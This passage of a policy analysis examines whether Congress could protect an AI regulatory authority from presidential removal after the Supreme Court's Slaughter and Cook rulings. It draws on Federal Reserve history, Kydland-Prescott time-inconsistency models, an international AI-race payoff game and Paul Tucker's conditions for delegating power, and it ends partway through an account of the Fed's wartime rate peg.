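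Under this ruling, whether Congress can protect an agency's leaders from removal depends on the work the agency does. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a mandate from Congress "against private parties". He did not think the FTC was a close case. Under some 80 statutes, it writes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases against them and sues them in federal court.

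Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, objected that independence was central to why Congress created these commissions, and that the public and regulated firms had relied on it. Roberts replied that an agency insulated from the president often just becomes more obedient to Congress. National Law Review says the ruling will affect dozens of agencies. Sotomayor listed the National Labor Relations Board among those in doubt.

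### The exception for the Fed

The Court had signaled the exception a year earlier. In May 2025, it let Trump's removal of members of two other boards take effect while the members' lawsuits continued. It distinguished the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices relied on the same history to hold that the governors' protection from removal is constitutional.

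Congress chartered the First Bank in 1791 at the urging of Treasury Secretary Alexander Hamilton. The government owned part of it, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. Hamilton thought officials would be tempted to use the bank for the government's immediate needs, and that even a suspicion of this would ruin its credit. Congress let the charter expire in 1811. After the War of 1812 brought severe financial instability, Congress created the Second Bank in 1816. The president appointed five of its 25 directors and could remove them, while stockholders chose the other 20. Andrew Jackson, who hated a bank he could not control, vetoed a bill to extend its charter in 1832. The country then had no central bank for almost eighty years and went through five financial panics before Congress created the Fed.

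Roberts concluded that the founders wanted to keep politics out of monetary policy and that the Fed does this for a larger economy. In his dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas disputed the comparison between the Fed and the early banks. He wrote that the early banks provided banking services to the government and had no power to regulate anyone. They did not officially set monetary policy or rescue other banks in a crisis. The Fed's designers admired Germany's central bank and considered the American tradition backward, and Woodrow Wilson then insisted on adding a government board to their plan. Roberts answered that the early banks did restrain state banks, and that a central bank need not stay as it was in 1791.

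The history also fits the Fed imperfectly because the early banks owed their independence to private stockholders, who chose most or all of the directors. By the Supreme Court's own account, the president could remove the few directors he appointed to the Second Bank. The president appoints all seven of the Fed's governors, and their independence comes from a rule limiting his power to remove them. The banks are good evidence that early Congresses wanted to keep presidents away from the money supply, but weaker evidence that a president may not dismiss his own appointees.

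Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have discussed the Fed's protection from removal. The government had not challenged it, and she wrote that the issue deserved more than a few paragraphs. According to the Congressional Research Service, she saw "serious tension" between the Fed's exception and *Slaughter*. The Fed's Board writes rules for banks, can fine a bank $1 million a day for breaking its reporting requirements, and bars individuals from working in banking. If the FTC exercises executive power when it gives orders to companies, it is hard to see why the Fed does not. The majority relied on the history and on the importance of leaving monetary policy alone, and did not claim that the Fed lacks executive power.

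Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a practical reason for settling the matter immediately. If the Court left it open, he wrote, people would not know whether the president could fire several governors at once, and the uncertainty could disrupt the world economy. This reason would not apply to a new AI authority, because no market or institution yet depends on its independence.

Only Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases. Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson voted to protect the officials in both. Thomas would protect neither agency. Barrett, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch voted against the FTC's protection and did not decide whether the Fed's is constitutional. Even if the three *Slaughter* dissenters favored protecting an AI authority, it would need two more votes. Roberts and Kavanaugh are the only other justices who have accepted any exception for an agency with regulatory powers.

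### What counts as cause

If an AI authority got the Fed's protection, how well it protected members would depend on how courts read the word "cause". The Trump administration argued in *Cook* that courts could not review the president's finding of cause at all, and that if they could, any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough. Cook argued that cause meant poor performance in office or ineligibility for it, so a private mortgage from before her appointment could never qualify as cause.

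The Court rejected both sides' definitions of cause. It held that judges can review a removal, because otherwise a president could fire a governor for no real reason and call it cause. It set a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. Judges should ask whether the conduct shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants someone "more congenial". They should defer to the president, but they do not have to accept a stated reason they don't believe.

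Roberts explained the threshold by its effect on governors who keep their jobs. If any mistake could justify removal, a governor would think about that before voting. An AI official deciding whether to delay a powerful company's product would have the same worry.

Before removing a governor, the president must also explain the evidence and give her a way to respond and a deadline. The Court took this requirement from opinions of 1901 and 1903, which said that an official with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before being removed. Thomas pointed out that the officials in both cases had lost, and that Congress usually says so when it wants a hearing. Roberts answered that they had lost because neither had a fixed term. He also mentioned that President William Howard Taft had set up a "committee of inquiry", the same name as Trump's committee on Cook, before deciding whether to dismiss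 two members of the Board of General Appraisers. Congress could avoid much of this argument in a law for an AI authority by listing the acceptable causes for removal and describing the hearing.

The Court did not fully define "cause" or decide whether Trump had it. ABA Journal reported that the lawsuit could take months or years and return to the Supreme Court.

The ruling confirmed that judges may keep an official in office during a lawsuit, but the official must show that she is likely to win. The Court let Slaughter's removal take effect before any final ruling, as it had for the two board members in May 2025. A dismissed AI commissioner would probably be in the same position, because a judge who expected the protection from removal to be struck down would have no reason to keep her in office.

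### Which AI powers are executive

The table applies *Slaughter* to six powers that Congress might give an AI authority. The Court has not ruled on any of these powers in the context of AI, so the middle column is a prediction.

| Power | Executive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing systems | Almost certainly | The authority decides whether a company may sell its product |
| Ordering a halt to training or release | Almost certainly | It commands a private company to stop |
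| Fining companies | Almost certainly | The Court cited the FTC's civil penalties as part of its power over private parties |
| Testing systems | If companies must submit to it | Compulsory testing enforces a law, while voluntary testing resembles research |
| Publishing findings | Probably not | Congress can have its own staff investigate and report |
| Advising Congress | No | Advice binds nobody |

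A license is less drastic than a halt order, but the legal analysis is the same. In both cases, officials apply a standard written by Congress to a particular company, which must obey the result. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors, and nothing in *Slaughter* suggests that the commission's technical subject would save its members' protection from removal. A halt order would be even harder to insulate, because the president could also claim that it affected his national security powers. Fines raise a separate problem because the Court has, since 2024, required jury trials for some penalties that agencies used to impose themselves.

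Testing is the hardest case. The authority exercises no power over a company that volunteers its new model for examination, but if the law requires the company to hand the model over, someone has to enforce that requirement, and enforcement is an executive function. Congress could have a protected body run the tests and the Justice Department sue companies that refuse them, which would give the president control over whether those lawsuits were brought.

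The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court might accept removal protection for other officials if the founding era offers a precedent. A precedent for an AI authority is hard to find. Slaughter's lawyers cited several early multimember boards, but Roberts answered that presidents could remove their members at will. The nearest early example of federal safety regulation may be the inspection of steamboats, whose boilers were prone to explode. In 1838 Congress had federal judges appoint inspectors of hulls and boilers. But that law came almost half a century after the First Congress, and in 1852 Congress put presidential appointees in charge of the inspectors.

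Long terms would not solve the problem. The Court noted in *Cook* that without a removal rule, a term only caps how long an official can serve. A president could dismiss an AI commissioner in the first week of a fourteen-year term.

Congress might protect the commissioners anyway and hope the courts would agree. If the courts disagreed, they would probably strike down the removal rule and leave the authority's powers in place, as the Supreme Court did with the CFPB. Legislators who had accepted a strong AI regulator because it would be independent would then have given the president control of it. They could guard against this by providing that certain powers lapse if a court strikes down the protection. A 1985 law on budget deficits similarly included a backup procedure in case the main one was ruled unconstitutional.

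### The argument for a second exception

A lawyer defending a protected AI authority would start with the Fed's power to impose fines and bans. The Court upheld the governors' protection from removal with the Fed's "existing enforcement authorities" intact, so at least one agency may give orders to private firms while its leaders are safe from dismissal at will. The lawyer could then turn to the Court's reasoning. Roberts asked whether the Fed was consistent with the principle behind the First Bank, without requiring it to match the bank itself. He emphasized Hamilton's fear that the mere suspicion of political control would destroy confidence in the bank. If the founders' principle was that politicians should not control decisions where short-term temptation is strong and public trust is fragile, it might also cover the release of dangerous AI systems.

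But Roberts described the principle much more narrowly, as keeping political interference out of monetary policy. Slaughter had also argued that Congress should be free to protect officials whenever it had reasonable grounds. The Court rejected that argument on the same day, because it would let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department from the president's control. A principle broad enough for AI would also cover drug approvals and nuclear safety, and would restore much of what *Slaughter* abolished. The argument for extending the principle to AI is serious, and a future Court might accept it, but the Court that decided these cases probably would not.

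### A body that only tests and reports

*Slaughter* left Congress free to create independent agencies that help it do its own work. An institute that tested AI systems with companies' consent and reported the results to Congress would fit this description, so Congress could probably protect its leaders from dismissal. In a 1976 case on campaign finance, the Court accepted that a commission whose members Congress helped choose could gather and publish information, but not enforce the law.

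Congress could also put the testers in an office of its own, like the Government Accountability Office. The president appoints the GAO's head, the comptroller general, to a fifteen-year term but cannot fire him. Congress can remove him for specified causes by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) shows the limits on what such an office can do. Under the 1985 deficit law, the comptroller general calculated how much to cut from federal programs and sent the president a report that looked like advice, but the president had to make the cuts. The Court struck this down seven to two. It held that interpreting a law and deciding what it requires is executive work, which Congress may not give to someone it can remove.

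The same problem would arise if a law barred companies from releasing an AI system until a congressional office certified it. The certificate would work as a license, so the office would be exercising executive power. If the office instead issued reports with no automatic legal effect, it would avoid this problem, but companies could ignore the reports unless customers, insurers or an executive agency acted on them.

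The boundary between Congress's own offices and the president's is still in dispute. Trump tried to fire Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Copyright Office, a part of the Library of Congress. The Court let her stay in her job while she sued, but said this was not a ruling on the merits. An office under Congress would also depend on Congress's continued support. Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on new technology, then stopped funding it in 1995.

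### A tribunal

Roberts also left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court, from removal. Congress could create a similar court for AI. If an executive agency ordered a company to delay a release, the company could ask the court to cancel the order. Or Congress could require the agency to get the court's approval before an order took effect.

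The precedents are mixed. In 1958 the Court protected from removal a member of a commission that only decided compensation claims from the Second World War. But in its May 2025 order, the Court thought that even the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears appeals from federal employees, probably exercised "considerable executive power". An AI tribunal would be safer if it only decided disputes that others brought to it and had no power to write rules or open investigations.

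A tribunal would protect companies better than it would protect the public. It could stop a president from using the agency to punish a company he disliked, but it would have no case to decide if he told the agency to leave a favored company alone.

### A private regulator under government supervision

FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, is a private corporation, so the president doesn't appoint or remove its leaders. In this respect, it resembles the First Bank more closely than a federal commission does. But the First Bank had no official power to punish its competitors, and courts let private bodies help enforce federal law only if a government agency supervises them.

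A lawsuit by the brokerage Alpine Securities tested how much government supervision FINRA needs. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine from the industry through a fast procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional, because expulsion would put the firm out of business before any government official had considered the case. The court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine without SEC review but let the rest of the proceeding continue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

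A private AI regulator could probably write standards, run tests and propose penalties. If it ordered a company to shut down a model, then under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a government agency would have to be able to review the order before the shutdown did irreversible harm. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss that agency's leaders at will. Requiring more government supervision would therefore give the president more control over the private regulator's most important decisions.

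### Protected staff under a removable head

Congress could let the president fire the head of an AI authority but protect lower-ranking officials from removal, such as a chief scientist in charge of testing. Jones Day's *SCOTUS except for Federal Reserve Board for-cause removal provisions governing independent agencies* (2026) notes that *Slaughter* does not directly address lower-ranking officers or civil servants, though the ruling invites lawsuits arguing that the president may remove them too.

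The main precedent for protecting such people is *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), in which the Court upheld, 7–1, a limit on firing independent prosecutors who investigated senior officials. *A President Unbound*, a law review article, quotes the *Morrison* opinion's reliance on *Humphrey's* and argues that *Slaughter* effectively overruled more than the one case it named. Roberts cited *Morrison* several times without saying he was overruling it, so the protection may survive for now. This protection would make it harder for a president to get test results changed by firing the scientists, but the president could still replace the head of the authority with someone who ignored the results.

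### A unit inside the Fed

Congress could give authority over AI to the Fed's governors, who already have protection from removal. The governors would have to make the AI decisions themselves, because placing a new agency within the Fed would not be enough to protect its leaders. The CFPB is legally a bureau within the Federal Reserve System, and its director still lost protection from removal.

In a footnote to *Cook*, Roberts wrote that the Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The Fed can already examine how banks use AI, because it supervises banks, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is far removed from monetary policy.

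Even the Fed's existing regulatory work has an uncertain status. In February 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*, that told independent agencies to submit important draft rules to the White House for review and told their staff to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law. The order exempted the Fed's monetary policy but expressly covered its supervision and regulation of banks. *Cook* protects the governors in all their work, including regulation, but Jones Day notes that important questions remain about how much executive power the Fed can exercise under that protection. The Court did not say whether a president could remove a governor for refusing to follow such an order on bank regulation.

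Giving the Fed authority over AI could also endanger its control of interest rates. A company could refuse to obey a halt order from the governors and argue in court that the governors' protection from removal was unconstitutional, as Seila Law did with the CFPB. The Court might take away only the Fed's authority over AI. But four of the nine justices in *Cook* did not endorse the Fed's exception, and if the company persuaded one more, the president could dismiss the people who set interest rates.

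## Do the reasons for delegating interest rates apply to decisions about AI?

Even if the courts let Congress insulate an AI authority, Congress would need a reason to do it. The usual reason for insulating a central bank is time inconsistency, the temptation to break a promise of low inflation once people have relied on it. Part of this argument applies to AI, because a government that restricts AI companies will also be tempted to loosen the restrictions later. But a promise to restrain American AI would achieve much less if foreign rivals advanced rapidly, and nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to tell whether an authority is doing what Congress asked.

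### Why a well-meaning government breaks its promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can produce too much inflation even without the obvious motive of winning elections. In the paper's model, the government wants what its citizens want, understands the economy and thinks ahead, so the problem is "not due to myopia". It still produces too much inflation because, by the time it chooses its policy, people have already acted on what they expected it to do, and it has no reason to take those expectations into account.

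"Rules Rather than Discretion," Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper, gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people build there anyway, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build. The government would have done better to rule out dams and levees in advance, if people had believed it.

Economists usually work through the inflation problem with a formula that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) traces to Robert Barro and David Gordon. In a simplified version, the government tries to minimize

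loss = π² + λ(y − k)²

Here π is inflation, y is output above its normal level, and k is the output gain the government wants, all in percent. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation. Output rises above normal only if inflation turns out higher than πᵉ, the rate people expected when they agreed on wages:

y = π − πᵉ

Unexpected inflation makes those wages cheaper for firms in real terms, so firms hire more workers.

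Suppose λ is 0.5 and k is 2, the government promises zero inflation, and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, output stays normal and the loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. Once people have agreed on wages, though, the government can cut the loss to 1.33 by letting inflation rise to 0.67 percent, which raises output by the same amount. So it breaks the promise. Workers and firms can do this calculation too, so they never believe it in the first place. Whatever rate they expect, the government's best response is

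π = λ(πᵉ + k) ÷ (1 + λ)

People's expectations are correct only when π and πᵉ both equal λk, or 1 percent. Output is then normal, as it would have been with no inflation, but the loss is 1² + 2 = 3 rather than 2.

One way out, which Rogoff (1985) argued for in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. If the banker's λ is 0.1, inflation settles at 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 percent. Society still judges the result with its own λ of 0.5, so its loss is 0.2² + 2 = 2.04, almost as low as it would be if the promise were kept.

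| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise believed and kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Promise believed, then broken | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| No believable promise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Rogoff's banker | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.04 |

Rogoff's banker handles unexpected events worse than a policymaker who shares society's preferences. Suppose an oil shortage would cut output by 3 percent if the central bank did nothing. The policymaker would accept enough inflation to limit the fall to 2 percent, but the banker would let output fall by 2.7 percent. In this example, society is still better off with the banker on average, unless the standard deviation of such shocks exceeds about 3.3 percent of output. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but limited weight. An AI authority run by unusually cautious people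 might similarly keep delaying a system after circumstances had changed, for example when the system had become the best defense against an attack. It is hard to say how much caution would be too much, because nobody has data on surprises in AI comparable to the decades of data economists have on oil shocks.

A government can also keep its promise in order to protect its reputation. In the example, breaking the promise gains the government 0.67 this year but loses it 1 next year if the public then expects 1 percent inflation. It therefore keeps its promise if it cares about next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Elections matter here because a government that might lose one in November may not care that much.

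### Does independence lower inflation?

In the model, independence lowers inflation without raising average unemployment, and early research seemed to confirm this. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen OECD countries. Countries where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and less stable inflation, but growth and unemployment differed little. Textbooks adopted their scatterplot of average inflation from 1955 to 1988, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*.

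The result was weaker in a larger group of countries. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) scored the central bank laws of up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on sixteen features, such as the length of the governor's term. Greater legal independence went with lower inflation in the industrial countries but not in the developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governments replaced the bank's governor more often, regardless of the bank's legal independence.

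Half of the weight in this index of independence goes to limits on the central bank's lending to the government, which have no equivalent in AI. Another 15 percent goes to the bank's legal goals, and a bank scores higher if its law puts price stability first. Only the remaining 35 percent covers the governor's appointment and dismissal and who decides policy, the kind of protection that Congress might copy for an AI authority. Even if a high score does lower inflation, the lending limits or the clear goal could account for most of the effect.

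Critics also doubt that the correlation shows cause and effect, since voters' dislike of inflation might explain it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, some of the early data also mixed years of fixed and floating exchange rates, under which central banks behave quite differently. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency* reports that researchers found the relationship "puzzlingly weak or non-existent" when they re-estimated it with the 1992 data and a newer measure.

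*Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2021) uses data on 60 countries from 1998 to 2010 to estimate how inflation in 2010 would have differed if every country had had a legally independent central bank for eleven years, compared with no country having one. In the raw data, inflation fell by 2.3 percentage points in countries with independent banks and by 1.0 points in the others. After adjusting for past inflation, political institutions, political instability and the central bank's openness, the main estimate was that independence raised inflation by only 0.01 points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1.48 to 1.50, so the results don't rule out a useful reduction. Inflation was also fairly low in those years, with a median of about 4 percent, so independence had less room to reduce it than in the 1970s.

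The results may also be mixed because reform works only in some political systems. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) found that inflation fell after central bank reforms mostly in countries with moderate limits on their leaders' power. Leaders who face few limits can ignore the law, as in Zimbabwe, where a 1995 act giving the central bank more independence did little to restrain the government. Where limits are strong, inflation tends to be low already. The United States has usually had strong limits, so legal independence may have mattered less there than the Fed's defenders think. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that their results do not prove causation, because governments choose when to reform and often do so as part of a wider anti-inflation program.

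They also found some evidence of what they call a seesaw effect. After Argentina and Colombia made their central banks independent in the early 1990s, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. Politicians seem to have used the budget to please supporters once they could no longer use loose monetary policy. A president who lost control over AI approvals might similarly turn to export controls or government contracts.

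Drechsel's study of presidents' contacts with the Fed supports the claim that successful political pressure causes inflation. The evidence that a statute prevents it is weaker. This suggests that a law giving an AI authority's members long terms might achieve little if the president could still influence them in other ways.

### Promises to AI companies

Within one country, the flood plain example fits AI better than the inflation model does. Suppose the government announces that no company may release a system that fails certain safety tests. A company then spends several billion dollars training a system that narrowly fails. By then the money is gone and customers are waiting, so officials may honestly conclude that the best remaining choice is to allow the release with a few extra safeguards. A company that expects this has less reason to spend money on safety at the start, when safety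 work would be cheapest.

An authority could more easily refuse to approve a company's AI system if the authority's members did not need the company's support. If companies expected a refusal, they might design their systems to pass, and the authority would rarely have to refuse one. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* applies the same idea to bank regulation.

But a government can sometimes avoid the problem without insulating anyone. In Kydland and Prescott's example, a law could stop people from building on the flood plain. The equivalent for AI would be to regulate training as well as release, so that officials decided before the company had spent the money. However, they would also have to decide before anyone could test the finished system.

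Time inconsistency is also too common for every instance to justify an independent agency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses the standard example of taxes on savings. A government wants to promise a moderate tax before people save, but once they have saved, it can take the money without discouraging saving that has already happened. People who foresee this save less. Yet Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* quotes the economist Alan Blinder's observation that "everyone leaves tax policy in the hands of elected officials". Supporters of an independent AI authority therefore have to explain why AI is more like interest rates than like taxes.

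### Promises between rival countries

A promise between countries is harder to keep than a promise to companies, because the US government cannot give orders to another country. Suppose the United States and a rival each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. The table gives illustrative payoffs for each country, with the American payoff first.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
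|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could each get from mutual restraint. Each would like to promise restraint, but neither has reason to believe the other's promise.

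This problem resembles the inflation problem, except that the promise is made to a rival government rather than to workers and firms. Workers and firms only want to predict inflation correctly and have made no promise of their own, so the problem is solved once they believe the central bank. A rival government that believes an American promise must still decide whether to keep its own.

If an authority had to restrain American companies regardless of what the rival did, the rival would gain by racing. It would get 4 instead of 3, and the United States would get 0, which is worse than the 1 it would get with no authority. In the inflation model, by contrast, the more firmly the central bank is committed to its promise, the better the result.

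Congress could instead require the authority to restrain American companies only as long as the rival restrained its own. If the authority noticed a breach immediately and lifted its limits, the rival would get 1 from racing and 3 from restraint. It would therefore choose restraint, and both countries could keep getting 3.

This works less well if the rival can hide a breach. It would then get 4 a year until the authority found out and 1 a year afterwards. Let δ be how much the rival values a payoff next year compared with the same payoff this year. Hiding a breach for n years is no better than restraint as long as

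4(1 − δⁿ) + δⁿ ≤ 3, or δⁿ ≥ 1/3

If δ is 0.8, the rival gains only if it can hide the breach for at least five years, but if δ is 0.5, two years are enough. A government that expects someone to win the race soon will care little about later years, so it might need only a short period of secrecy. The public learns the inflation rate every month, but a country may be able to keep a training run secret for much longer.

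The authority also may not need to be independent. If the rival would respond to an American breach in the same way, a patient president would keep the agreement without being forced to. Insulation helps only if elected officials care less about the future than the authority's members do, and if the rival knows this. Insulation could also do harm when someone has to decide whether the rival has cheated. An authority that waited for proof might respond too late, and much of the evidence would come from intelligence agencies that report to the president.

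These conclusions assume that racing together is better than being left behind. Someone who thinks an unrestrained race could kill most people would assign that race a payoff far below 0. If American restraint reduced the danger even while the rival raced, the United States would do better to hold back alone, and an unconditional promise would make sense. Much of the disagreement over unilateral restraint of AI is about this payoff, and changing how the authority is run would not settle it.

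### When to give power to unelected officials

In *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets out conditions a task should meet before a democracy gives it to an independent agency. Money and Banking reproduces seven of them. The country must have a commitment problem to solve and a goal that Congress can specify. The public's preferences must be fairly stable, and the agency's tools must be likely to work. The agency should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses. Legislators must be able to oversee it, and its officials must care about being respected for doing the job well. A review of the book, The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), condenses the list to five and calls it demanding.

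AI decisions can involve a commitment problem, as the examples of the company and the rival country show. Of the conditions for delegation, a measurable goal is the one they are least likely to meet. Tucker (2020) writes in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, "Ostensibly committing to something vague or indeterminate is hardly commitment at all." He contrasts a rule, such as requiring banks to hold capital equal to a fixed percentage of their assets, with a standard, such as requiring them to be prudent. An order to "keep AI safe" would be a standard, and almost any decision could be said to satisfy it.

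Congress might try to state the goal as a number. For financial stability, Tucker suggests a limit on how often crises should be expected, according to Money and Banking. A similar goal for AI might be to keep the risk of a catastrophe below 1 percent a year. Suppose that one authority meets this goal exactly and another lets the risk rise to 5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be:

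competent authority: 0.99¹⁰ = 90%

failing authority: 0.95¹⁰ = 60%

Ten quiet years are the most likely result whether an AI authority is working or failing, so Congress could learn little from them about which kind it had. It could detect a failing central bank much sooner from inflation figures.

Test results are the obvious substitute, since an authority can collect them before anything goes wrong. But Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Systems improve until they get nearly every question on a test right, after which the test can't distinguish between them. Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a company may change a system after the test. Two of the three writers have worked on AI in government, Nguyen as the National Security Agency's chief AI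 officer and Tabassi as chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

They do not think the government should wait for better science. They recommend certifying a company's safety procedures and monitoring its systems continuously, instead of certifying one system based on one test. They also want the regulator to admit that its early findings are provisional. Congress could then check whether companies followed the procedures, but that may not show that their systems were safe. A fixed test score would be easier to check, but also easier for companies to game.

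Imperfect measurement does not rule out independence. Money and Banking points out that the Fed's work on financial stability also lacks a numerical goal and relies on banks' confidential information, so outsiders find it harder to judge than interest rate policy. The commentary still favors independence for this work because the temptation to relax rules during a boom is so strong. An AI authority could make the same argument, but it would start with less experience and weaker measurements than bank supervisors have.

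Public preferences about AI are less settled than those about inflation, which few people want. Company leaders and the president, for example, disagree about how dangerous AI is. Most people would probably support a narrow goal such as preventing AI from helping someone make a biological weapon. However, Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public would not trust a body that tested only for what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Adding those subjects might make the authority more popular, but it would also require decisions on which voters disagree much more. Tucker wants an agency with several goals to have them ranked. A law that told an AI authority to protect both safety and American leadership, without saying which came first, would leave the hardest choice to its members. (The Fed's unranked goals do not meet this requirement either.)

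The authority's tools are also less proven than interest rates. Central banks have used interest rates for generations, although economists still argue about newer tools such as large bond purchases. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no public or private institution has evaluated frontier AI at scale. Tucker also wants a community of outside experts who can tell whether an agency's methods work. In AI, many of those experts work for the companies the authority would regulate.

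An interest rate cut helps borrowers and hurts savers, but the FOMC sets one rate for the whole economy and does not choose which borrowers benefit. An AI authority that delayed one company's system would directly help that company's competitors. Tucker would not let independent agencies impose ruinous fines, and an order to halt a training run could cost a company as much as such a fine. Some of the authority's decisions would also affect military power, and presidents are unlikely to leave those decisions to anyone else.

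In these respects an AI authority looks more like the CFPB than the FOMC. Tucker cites the CFPB as a case of delegating too much to an independent agency. Money and Banking adds that consumer protection is intensely political, that neither its policies nor its tools are settled, and that Congress has no clear basis for judging the bureau's performance. The same is true of AI regulation in 2026. The CFPB's legal protections also did not stop opponents of the bureau from taking control of it.

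### What would keep the officials faithful

Rogoff's banker keeps inflation low because the model assumes a banker who dislikes inflation. Pohoață, Diaconașu and Negru (2023), in *The independence of Central Banks, a reductio ad impossibile*, ridicule this figure as a "Prince Charming". Their paper is a polemic, and much of it is about whether central banks control inflation at all. But the complaint about the banker is fair, because insulating officials from the president does not give them a reason to do what Congress wants.

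Tucker sees the same gap in the research that followed Kydland and Prescott, and fills it with an idea from the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini. Officials may stick to their goal because they want the respect of the public and their profession more than they want popularity or their next job. A politician facing an election has stronger reasons to give up the goal. Tucker adds that this works only in a society that still honors people for doing their duty.

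The desire for respect can also lead officials away from their goal. Pohoață and colleagues quote Milton Friedman's suspicion that central bankers cared most about avoiding accountability and gaining prestige. Prestige keeps officials faithful to their goal only if the people who award it can tell whether they have done the job. Economists can compare a central bank's record with its inflation target. An AI authority's record would be harder to judge, and many of the people best qualified to judge it would work for AI companies. They might most admire the official who never delayed a release, and could offer that official a job. Nguyen and colleagues would make AI evaluation a separate profession with stable careers and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators would not treat it as a step toward a job at an AI company. If this worked, the authority's members could seek the respect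 of qualified people outside the companies, but a profession takes years to develop.

### The democratic objection

The main objection to an insulated AI authority is that voters could not remove its members. Tucker raises this objection in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, although he defends independent central banks. He writes that people can vote out a government that fails badly, but not unelected officials. Judges cannot fix this problem, because they can make an agency obey the law but cannot give the public a say in what it does. The objection is especially serious for AI because the authority could do great harm by being too lax or too strict, and the public might have no say over either mistake.

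One reply is that Congress would still set the authority's goal and could change or abolish it. This defends the Fed's control of interest rates well, because any member of Congress can see the inflation rate and ask why it is too high. Tucker adds that legislators must understand what they have delegated. He thinks they could explain to a voter why low inflation is good, but doubts they could explain the economic theory behind a formula for setting interest rates. An AI law that relied on test thresholds would have the same weakness as such a formula. If members of Congress did not know what a passing score meant, the authority would in practice choose its own goal.

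Tucker's second reply is that an independent central bank protects the elected legislature from the president. Creating money can work like a tax, because inflation reduces the value of people's savings and the government's debts. A president who controlled the money supply could fund spending without asking Congress for taxes, so Tucker concludes that the president is the last person who should have this power. The argument applies only partly to AI. Approving an AI system does not raise money for the president, so Congress would keep its control over taxes. But a president who decided which companies could release their systems might reward supporters and punish critics. This is a reason to keep the president out of decisions about individual companies, though courts could also limit such favoritism.

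Congress could also write more of the rules itself. Tucker thinks ordinary regulation should start from a detailed law that judges apply case by case, and that any departure from this needs a justification. For AI, the justification would be that a detailed law might be out of date within a year. That supports letting an agency update the rules, but a department under the president could update them just as quickly.

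Narrower independence would answer more of the objection. Congress could decide which dangers were unacceptable, let an insulated body determine whether a particular system posed them, and leave elected officials free to approve the system anyway. Tucker accepts such overrides if the statute openly provides for them and officials who use them tell Congress and the public. A president could then approve a system that had failed its tests, but would have to do so publicly and take the blame if it caused harm.

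## What changes when the decisions concern national security?

Presidents have a stronger claim to make decisions about national security than about interest rates. They command the armed forces, control classified information, and can restrict exports without asking any independent agency. Even the Fed gave up control of interest rates during the Second World War and did not regain it until 1951. An AI authority would face presidential claims to control its decisions much more often than the Fed does, because some of the systems it tested could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons.

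### How the Fed lost control of interest rates

In April 1942, four months after the United States entered World War II, the Fed agreed at the Treasury's request to hold the interest rate on short-term Treasury bills at 0.375 percent. It also kept the rate on long-term government bonds from rising above 2.5 percent. Romero's *The Treasury-Fed Accord* explains that the Fed did this by buying whatever government securities other investors did not want at those rates. It paid with new money, so it lost control of how much money it created.

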